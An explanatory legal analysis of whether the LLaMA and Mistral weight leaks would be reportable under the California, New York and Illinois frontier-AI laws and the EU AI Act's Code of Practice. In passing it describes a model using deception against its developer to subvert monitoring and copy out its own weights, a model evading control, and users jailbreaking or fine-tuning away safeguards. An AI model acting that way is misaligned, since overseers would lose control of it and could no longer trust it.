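# Would the LLaMA and Mistral weight leaks be reportable under today's AI incident laws?

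## Model weights, leaks and the three questions a reporting law asks

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions of them, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer stores the weights as a file, and anyone with a copy can run or modify the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

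Model weights have leaked more than once. The best-known leaks happened before California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to the authorities, and before the European Union's AI Act imposed a comparable duty. In those leaks, the weights apparently got out through people who had received them with the developer's permission, so it is unclear whether a duty to report "unauthorized access" would apply.

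### Using the service and holding the file

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied freely available weights under a 2023 presidential order, describes weights as numerical values that encode what a model has learned. Running a model also takes its architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations that use the weights, and a sufficiently powerful computer. Neither is much of an obstacle to a thief, according to a 2024 study of weight security by the research institute RAND. The architecture is a far smaller piece of information, which a thief might even infer from the structure of the weights. Most of what a developer pays for is in the weights, and running the model costs little by comparison. RAND put that cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's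 GPT-4.

Most users of a commercial model have no access to its weights. They type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. NTIA points out that users can still get around a closed model's safeguards with carefully built prompts, which is called jailbreaking. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and this can have the same effect. Even then, the developer has a chance to notice and respond.

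Someone who has the weights file can fine-tune the safeguards away, share the altered model, and run it on a private machine where the developer can't see how it is used.

The developer also cannot get the file back, because deleting one copy leaves the others untouched. A hosting site may agree to remove the weights, but NTIA notes that people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means, such as BitTorrent, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another with no central server to shut down. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on openly released models, likewise treats release as irreversible. A model's size may slow its spread, but it doesn't give the developer a way to recall the file. Very large models usually need a commercial data centre to run, so NTIA thinks legal tools such as takedown requests may have more effect on them than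 on a model that fits on a laptop. RAND adds that frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up terabytes, which makes it easier to spot someone copying them.

### How weights leave a developer

Model weights can leave a developer's control with its consent, without it, or partly with it, and the last case causes most of the legal difficulty.

The simplest case is open release, in which the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model this way, using BitTorrent. After an open release, guarding particular copies serves no purpose, as RAND observes, and the model's weights can no longer be leaked.

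A developer can also give the weights to selected researchers under a licence with conditions such as noncommercial use or a ban on redistribution. NTIA counts access for vetted researchers as an intermediate form of release and warns that restrictions in AI licences can be hard to enforce.

Delivery to a customer is the commercial counterpart of the research licence. Some organisations will not send their data to a developer's servers and want to run the model on their own. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which works on US nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. A computer has to load a model's weights to run it, so there is presumably a copy inside that network, although the announcement did not cover custody of the file.

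Outsiders can also steal weights. RAND's study distinguishes 38 kinds of attack on weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Security specialists use the word "exfiltration" for taking data out of the place where its owner keeps it, and the legal texts discussed later use the word too.

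People with legitimate access can also leak the weights. An employee can copy the file, and so can a partner, meaning a researcher, customer or contractor to whom the developer has lawfully given the weights or access to them. In a partner leak, a partner or one of its staff releases the weights to outsiders without the developer's permission. This involves an onward transfer, in which someone passes a lawfully received copy to someone not entitled to it. Nobody breaks in, and the developer's servers may record nothing unusual, since the copying can happen entirely on the partner's side.

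In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers leaked one of the company's models online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.

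RAND counted at least one case "and arguably two" in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on both.

### The three questions

An incident-reporting law of this type puts the duty on the developer. The person who leaked the file has no report to make. Whether the developer would have had to report a given leak comes down to three questions:

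1. Does the law cover the developer and the model?
2. Is the event of a kind that the law lists?
3. If the law has a harm condition, did the event meet it?

A single "no" ends the matter. Where a law has no harm condition, the first two answers decide it.

Coverage depends heavily on how much computation went into training. The three state laws start at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ belongs to its most regulated class. These thresholds exclude small developers and ordinary models, however serious the leak.

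The answer to the event question depends on how the law is worded and how the weights got out. A hacker who copies the file has clearly had unauthorized access to it. It is harder to argue that "unauthorized access" covers a posting by an approved researcher, who had permission to hold the file but not to post it.

A harm condition requires an event to have already caused a stated harm, such as death or bodily injury, before anyone has to report it. This condition is hard for a leak to meet because any injury would come from what a later user does with the model, possibly many months later and on a machine that nobody monitors. Someone would then have to trace the injury back to the leaked copy. Under a law with such a condition, a developer could know that its weights were public and still not have to report the leak.

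It is useful to keep the three answers separate because a leak can be unreportable for quite different reasons. If the model was too small, a legislature would have to lower the size threshold to cover the leak. Lowering it would make no difference if the leak was exempt because the law covers only unauthorized access and the leaker had authorized access, or because nobody was hurt.

### Estimating training compute

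The quantity behind the coverage thresholds is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Outsiders can usually estimate it from two figures that many developers publish, the number of parameters (for this purpose, the number of weights) and the number of tokens of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

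The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token used in training. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models improve with scale, uses the same count of two plus four.

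The European Commission (2025) gives the formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models and works it through for an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/130 of the threshold for the EU presumption and about 1/1,300 of the threshold in the state laws. A developer would need to train something like a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens to exceed 10²⁶ operations.

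The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, so *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the active ones. This choice can determine whether a model exceeds the EU threshold. Trinity Large, a model in the study's table, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, while counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

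If the number of tokens is unknown, the Commission's guidelines let developers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. With either method, the Commission expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30 per cent. When assessing whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission counts the developer's fine-tuning as well as the main training run. If the developer started from existing weights, it also counts the compute used to produce them. For a model built on another company's model, that earlier compute can easily exceed the compute used for fine-tuning.

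### Why each leak needs testing twice

The LLaMA models and Mistral's leaked model date from a period of smaller training runs. If the compute estimate puts a model below the threshold, the analysis stops at the coverage question and leaves open whether today's definitions include partner leaks. That second question matters for the next leak, which may well involve a model above the threshold.

So it makes sense to apply the questions to each old leak twice. The first pass uses the facts as they were, including the size of the model. The second assumes that the model is large enough, and its developer the right sort of company, for today's laws to cover both. Everything else stays the same: who had the weights, on what terms, how the file got out, and what harm anyone has traced to it.

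This substitution works best for the event question, because a researcher breaks a licence in the same way whether the model has seven billion parameters or a trillion. It is less reliable for the harm question. A model with far more training might do damage that its small predecessor could not, so a lack of recorded harm after a 2023 leak is weak evidence about what would follow the leak of a much bigger model. Size could also limit the harm, since few people own the hardware to run a trillion-parameter model and fewer would bother to keep a copy. The second pass can therefore show whether the recorded harm would have met a harm condition, but not how much harm the leak of a larger model would cause.

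Neither pass makes an old leak reportable now. Under the EU Act and the state laws, Meta has no duty today to report what happened in March 2023, and Mistral has none for January 2024. The EU Act can still apply to old models. According to the European Commission, the duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

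## The definition shared by California, New York and Illinois

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first of the three state laws, in September 2025. New York's legislature then rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble SB 53. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

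Each law requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" and defines that term in four clauses. The clause most relevant to leaks covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury".

This clause has the same wording in the California bill (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate's *Section 1420*, 2026) and Illinois Public Act 104-0538 (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), apart from capital letters and closing punctuation. The enrolled Illinois bill, the version the General Assembly sent to the governor, also has the clause. Another law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three statutes as using one "core regulatory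 template".

None of the three laws defines "unauthorized", "access", "exfiltration" or "bodily injury". The injury doesn't have to be serious, and one injured person is enough. Stolen money, damaged property and lost trade secrets don't count under this clause, however large the loss.

The sentence is ambiguous in two places. California's law has applied for less than a year and the other two do not apply yet, so courts have had little chance to resolve either ambiguity.

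### How far "unauthorized" reaches

"Unauthorized" comes directly before "access". It could apply to access, modification and exfiltration, or to access alone. If it applies to access alone, any modification or exfiltration that led to an injury would count, even if it was authorized.

The better reading is that "unauthorized" describes all three items in the list, mainly because of the second, "modification". Developers modify weights every time they train a model. Suppose a company updates its own chatbot and the new version gives a user advice that injures him. If the clause covered authorized modifications, that routine update would be a critical safety incident, even though the clause is plainly about security. So "unauthorized" has to apply to "modification", and there is no grammatical reason to apply it to the second item but not the third. Elsewhere the same laws use the phrase "unauthorized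 modification or transfer" of weights, which suggests that the drafters thought of modification as something a person may or may not have permission to do.

The result is much the same whether or not "exfiltration" itself implies a lack of permission. It usually does, and the definition then requires a lack of permission even if "unauthorized" doesn't modify "exfiltration". If the word is neutral, "unauthorized" is needed to exclude cases such as a developer copying its own weights to a second data centre.

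On this reading, permission is a separate question for each event. Someone may be allowed to open a file but not to copy it out of the building, so authorized access does not by itself make an exfiltration authorized. The case of a partner who lawfully held a copy on its own machines is harder to decide, because it depends on the licence or contract.

### Which events need an injury

The closing words could modify all three events or only exfiltration, the last in the list. They cannot modify "weights", because the verb "results" is singular. They could conceivably modify "a frontier model", but then whether a break-in was reportable would depend on whether the model had ever hurt anyone, even in an unrelated accident.

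American courts have two rules of thumb, one supporting each reading. Under the last-antecedent rule, a qualifying phrase applies only to the nearest item it can sensibly describe. Under the series-qualifier canon, a qualifying phrase that follows a list of parallel items applies to every item. Judges will drop either rule if the rest of the text supports the other reading.

Here the rest of the text favours applying the harm condition to the whole list. The comma after the final "of" in "exfiltration of, the model weights" marks the weights as the shared object of all three nouns. The injury phrase comes after that object, outside the list, so it most naturally qualifies all three.

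The alternative also produces strange results. A developer would have to report an intruder who only looked at the weights, but would not have to report one who stole them unless someone died. In practice, the developer would usually have to report an outside thief anyway, because the thief needs access before copying anything, and that unauthorized access would already be reportable. The condition on exfiltration would therefore affect almost no cases except those where the thief had permission to access the weights.

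There is a reasonable argument from the laws' purpose that a leak should be reportable before anyone is hurt. The California legislature found that timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and requiring an injury first serves that aim badly. The laws also set a shorter deadline for an incident that "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but this does not necessarily mean that an incident can come before any harm, because the deadline applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. It would cover, for example, a leaked model that has injured one person and threatens others.

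The stated purpose may help a court choose between two plausible readings, but it is a weak ground for ignoring a condition that the legislature wrote down. New York's first version, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, required only evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so drafters had alternative wording available. The stated purpose is a better argument for amending the clause.

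It is less clear how closely the leak and the injury must be linked. Elsewhere the laws use the test of whether a developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to harm. The phrase "results in" sounds stricter, and a developer could argue that the injury was caused by the stranger who misused a leaked copy.

### Whether the other clauses could catch a leak

The definition's three remaining clauses cover catastrophic harm, loss of control and deception by a model. Each could apply to a leak, but only in unusual circumstances.

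The first of them is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must be doing one of these things:

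- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A leaked model could be involved in such an incident, and the word "storage" makes it easier to count poorly guarded weights as the developer's contribution. This clause also has no test of authorization. It matters most when nobody is hurt. For example, if a leaked copy ran a cyberattack on its own and destroyed $2 billion of property, the event would be reportable. It probably wouldn't be if a criminal directed the same attack step by step, because there would be meaningful human oversight. The New York and Illinois laws exclude lost equity value, so a fall in the developer's own share price after a leak doesn't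 count towards their $1 billion threshold.

"Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" more likely refers to the model's behaviour, although in ordinary English a company whose weights are on BitTorrent has lost control of its model. California's legislative findings list loss of control, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as an example of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". If losing the file were enough, the weights clause would also be largely redundant, because almost every theft of weights would fall under both clauses. The wide reading would remove the argument about whether a partner had authorization, but it would still require death or bodily injury.

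The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that tricked its developer in order to copy out its own weights might qualify as soon as it did so. The clause does not cover a person who leaks the weights, even if they deceive the developer, because it applies only to deception by the model.

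### Which developers and models the laws cover

All three laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed the threshold.

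In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The Illinois definition leaves out the intention to use that much computing power. A company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the original developer used nearly all the computing power.

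The reference to intention creates a gap for thefts during training. A developer comes under the California law as soon as it starts a large enough run, but a model is a frontier model only if it "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If someone stole a half-finished model at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would already be a frontier developer, but the stolen file might not yet be a frontier model.

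A frontier developer has the same duty to report whatever its revenue. A "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, has further duties. In New York and Illinois, only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research on AI models. The exemption does not cover a company that lends its weights to one of those universities.

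Under California and Illinois law, a frontier developer "is encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. New York's reporting rules, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), contain no such provision.

The invitation fits badly with the definition because the weights clause covers only the weights of a frontier model. Strictly speaking, the leak of a smaller model can never be a critical safety incident. The invitation makes sense only if a developer treats the smaller model as a frontier model when applying the definition, and then the harm condition presumably applies too. The invitation is also addressed to frontier developers, which leaves out a company that has never trained a model that large. All three laws do provide for reports from members of the public, so someone who spots leaked weights on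 a message board could file one.

### Securing weights and sharing them

These laws also require large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Only New York's version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, requires a description "in detail".

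This wording fits a partner leak much better than the incident definition does. "Transfer" describes passing on a file and doesn't imply a break-in, and "internal or external parties" covers a company's own staff as well as outsiders such as researchers and customers. The wording also doesn't require harm. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and in New York and Illinois it faces the same fines if it doesn't. If a developer promised in its framework to encrypt every partner's copy but sent one out unencrypted, it could be in breach even though the leak that followed was not reportable.

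The laws don't define "unreleased", but the word describes the weights. If customers can reach a model only through an API, its weights are therefore unreleased even though the model is on the market. The same reasoning probably covers weights sent to a few hundred approved researchers, although a developer could argue that this was a limited release. Outsiders may not be able to check how developers protect such copies, because the laws let them redact the published framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

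Sharing a frontier model can also count as deploying it. A developer deploys a model when it lets an outsider use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. By the time it deploys the model, the developer must publish a transparency report with details including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it is not deployment. Illinois adds "researching" to that exception.

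A developer can therefore send weights to a testing contractor without publishing anything, but delivering them to a paying customer for everyday use is a deployment. Outside Illinois, it is less clear whether releasing weights under a research licence is a deployment. Some research teams evaluate the model itself, for example by measuring its biases, while others use it as a tool for studying something else, such as medical records, which is closer to ordinary use.

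None of this affects the weights clause, which doesn't mention deployment. If the harm condition is met, a leak is reportable whether or not the model was ever deployed. A leak also doesn't count as deployment by the developer, because someone else made the file available.

### What is in force in December 2026

California's duties have applied since 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

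| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report on deployment | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a framework that covers security of unreleased weights | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Commission a yearly independent audit | None | None | 1 January 2028 |

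California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition includes an injury, so the reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the injury, not from when it finds its weights online. If it finds them in March and first learns in October that someone used them to hurt a person, the deadlines run from October.

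In California, developers and the public report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal. The law requires the reporting form to include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer is therefore the first to interpret the clause when giving those reasons. New York's reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Both states' laws require the agencies to set up a reporting mechanism.

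Officials could fill some gaps later. New York's new office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements, although it probably could not use a rule to remove a harm condition in the statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

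The public may not learn of a report. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), but nothing had displaced these three statutes by early December 2026. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

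The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without a federal statute. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. None of these measures is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law than the three considered here, but Colorado replaced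 it before any court ruled.

Congress could override the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI systems, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed treating the federal rules as a floor, which would displace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. If Congress adopted a federal reporting duty with no harm condition, the states' weights clause would be weaker on this point.

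## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's rules on serious incidents are in the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act applies to every company that puts a sufficiently capable model on the EU market, but its list of reportable harms does not include the theft of weights. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting exfiltration, but applies only to companies that have signed it. If weights leak and nobody is hurt, the duty to report depends on how the Code relates to the Act.

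### The duty in the Act

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is, roughly, a developer that puts a model on the market under its own name. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a provider with careless security can breach the Act even if it has no incident to report.

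Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes at least one of the following, whether directly or indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus, changed a few definitions in Article 3 but did not change the definition of a serious incident or amend Article 55, so both are still the law. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day the Omnibus took effect.

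The EU list's harm condition differs from the one in the three state laws. It covers damage to property and infrastructure, which the states' weights clause leaves out. It is narrower for injuries, because the harm to health must be serious, whereas California's law covers any bodily injury. Its causal test is looser because an indirect link is enough, so a developer would find it harder to blame whoever misused the leaked copy.

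Losing the weights is not on the list, but a leak could arguably cause a listed harm by itself in two ways. It is doubtful that the first, serious harm to the developer's property, would apply. A large model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but copying leaves the original file intact, so the developer loses only exclusive control. The list puts harm to property in the same phrase as harm to the environment, which makes it unlikely to cover the value of a commercial secret. The second is a breach of fundamental rights. A model can memorise parts of its training text, and if these include personal data, releasing the weights might breach data-protection law. That could make some leaks reportable, but only if someone could show that the data was in the weights and that the leak broke the law.

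The phrase "AI system" is another problem. The Act treats a model as a component that other companies can build into systems, and a weights file on BitTorrent is only the component. Read strictly, the definition might never apply to a model alone. That would make Article 55(1)(c) nearly pointless, because it places the reporting duty on model providers. The Act's explanatory preamble supports a broader reading. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* reproduces a passage from it about cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A provider whose leaked model has hurt someone therefore probably can't rely on the word "system" to avoid reporting. However, the recital doesn't add theft to the list of harms.

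### Which models the duty covers

A dense model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same model would use only about an eighth of the compute at which the state laws start to apply. If it leaked and someone died as a result, the developer might have to report the leak to the EU but not to California, New York or Illinois.

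A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the capabilities that create systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to consider raising it or making the presumption easier to contest. The Omnibus made neither change, although the Commission keeps its power to change the threshold.

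The Commission's guidelines for providers also give a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rule of thumb for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The small model in the Commission's worked example, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, falls just below it. Providers of models above 10²³ FLOP have duties on matters such as documentation and copyright, but Article 55 applies only if the model also has systemic risk. Providers of most models between the two figures therefore have no duty under Article 55 to report a leak, however much harm follows.

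Size is not the only test. The Act applies to models on the EU market, which means that someone has supplied them there "in the course of a commercial activity", for payment or free of charge. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It also excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. These limits could matter a good deal for a leak:

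- If someone steals a model during training, the provider can argue that the Act did not yet apply.
- If a company has given a model only to approved academics, it can argue that it never put the model on the market. The Commission could reply that free copies count when a business hands them out for commercial reasons.
- If a paying customer has the weights, the model is much more clearly on the market, unless the arrangement was only a private test.

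The Code starts earlier. Its signatories undertake to manage risks, and to track serious incidents, along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

### What signing the Code changes

The Code describes in detail how a provider can meet its duties under the Act. Signing is optional, but a company that declines must still comply with Article 55 and show by some other means that it does.

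Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the roughly 26 companies that first signed the Code of Practice, according to Euronews (2025), while Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. In September 2026 the European Commission still listed Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents.

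According to the Omnibus's recitals, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding implementing act, and instead requires it to publish an assessment of the code's adequacy. Providers can still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

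A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code has not necessarily broken the law, but it has lost its easiest way to prove that it complied. After a leak today, Mistral, which signed the Code, would have to deal with its wording on exfiltration, while Meta, which did not sign, could argue from the Act alone.

### The five-day deadline

Commitment 9 of the Code covers incident reporting, and Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines. Most of the events in Measure 9.3 come from the Act's definition of a serious incident, but the cybersecurity breach does not.

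| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | In Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

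The reporting period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion about what caused the event is enough. If the measure covers theft without injury, a developer that finds its weights on a message board on 3 March must report by 8 March, unless circumstances are exceptional. Under the state laws, the developer could wait until it learned that someone had been hurt.

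After the first report, the signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A signatory whose weights leaked could probably meet that test with takedown requests and a new risk assessment, and then stop sending updates, even if strangers were still sharing the file and it could not be recalled.

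### What counts as exfiltration

The Code's glossary defines exfiltration of model weights as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from "their secure storage" by the model itself or "an unauthorised actor".

The Code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", which is wider than the ordinary meaning of taking something away. An intruder who opened the weights file and copied nothing could meet the definition. The state laws list access and exfiltration as separate events.

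The glossary doesn't define "associated assets", which could include the code needed to run the model or saved copies of the partly trained model. "Model" means a general-purpose model with systemic risk and, depending on the context, can refer to a particular version. So a developer could not dismiss a theft merely because the thief took a fine-tuned version or one without safeguards.

"Secure storage" is harder to apply. A company that left its weights on an unprotected server could argue that they were never in secure storage and so could not have been exfiltrated. That reading would reward carelessness, and the Code's recitals call for readings that serve its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A sensible reading would also cover storage that should have been secure.

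The storage also doesn't have to belong to the developer, since "their" refers to the weights and assets. The Code's security appendix supports this reading by requiring signatories to account for every stored copy of unreleased weights, "across all devices and locations", normally with an internal registry. A customer's server on that registry could well count as secure storage. A researcher's laptop holding an unencrypted copy would be harder to count, although the developer should have known about that copy too.

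The state laws use "unauthorized" to describe the act, while the Code uses it to describe the person. The difference doesn't matter for a hacker, but it might for an approved researcher who posts the weights. The Code's definition gives no rule for deciding whether such a researcher is an authorised actor. Another part of the Code gives "model leakage/theft" as examples of model exfiltration, and its definition of insider threats includes accidental leakage, so the drafters were considering more than break-ins.

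The definition of exfiltration does not require harm. Measure 9.3 does require a "serious" cybersecurity breach, but any event that meets the definition of exfiltration should count as one. The measure covers serious breaches "including" exfiltration, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing examples that form the minimum content of a term. This makes it difficult for a developer to argue that a particular theft was minor.

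### Whether a harmless theft is a serious incident

If someone steals a signatory's weights and, as far as anyone knows, does nothing with them, Measure 9.3 appears to require a report within five days. But under the Code's glossary, where the Code uses a term from Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation. "Serious incident" is such a term, and the theft has caused none of the harms in its definition in Article 3(49).

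The developer can therefore argue that it has nothing to report. Under Commitment 9, developers promise to report serious incidents, and Measure 9.3 only sets the deadlines. On this view, the five-day deadline applies only when a breach has also caused a listed harm. The deadline would still have some effect, because a developer would have five days instead of 15 to report property damage that followed a theft. The required contents of a report also fit this view, since they include "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group".

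The leaks fit the Code's definition of a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but didn't. If harmless thefts of weights counted as serious incidents, they couldn't also be near misses, and the term would lose its most obvious example involving weights.

The argument for reporting starts from the measure's wording. A signatory must send the first report if its model's involvement "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach. That sentence doesn't use the term "serious incident", and it lists the breach as a separate outcome, alongside death and damage to infrastructure. The other outcomes closely follow the Act's list, so the drafters presumably added this one on purpose, and it would be odd to do so only to shorten a deadline. Companies can also promise more than the law requires.

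The developer has the better legal argument. Under the glossary, the Act prevails in conflicts of this kind, and a voluntary code cannot add a new category of harm to Article 3(49). If a signatory did not report a harmless theft, the Commission would have difficulty showing a breach of Article 55(1)(c) on that ground alone.

Even so, a cautious signatory would probably report. The Code lists exfiltration by name and gives signatories only five days to report it, which leaves little time to dispute definitions. Under the Code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that didn't report would be relying on a disputed reading, and it would look much worse if somebody later used the stolen copy to cause harm. Meta would face less of this pressure because it did not sign the Code.
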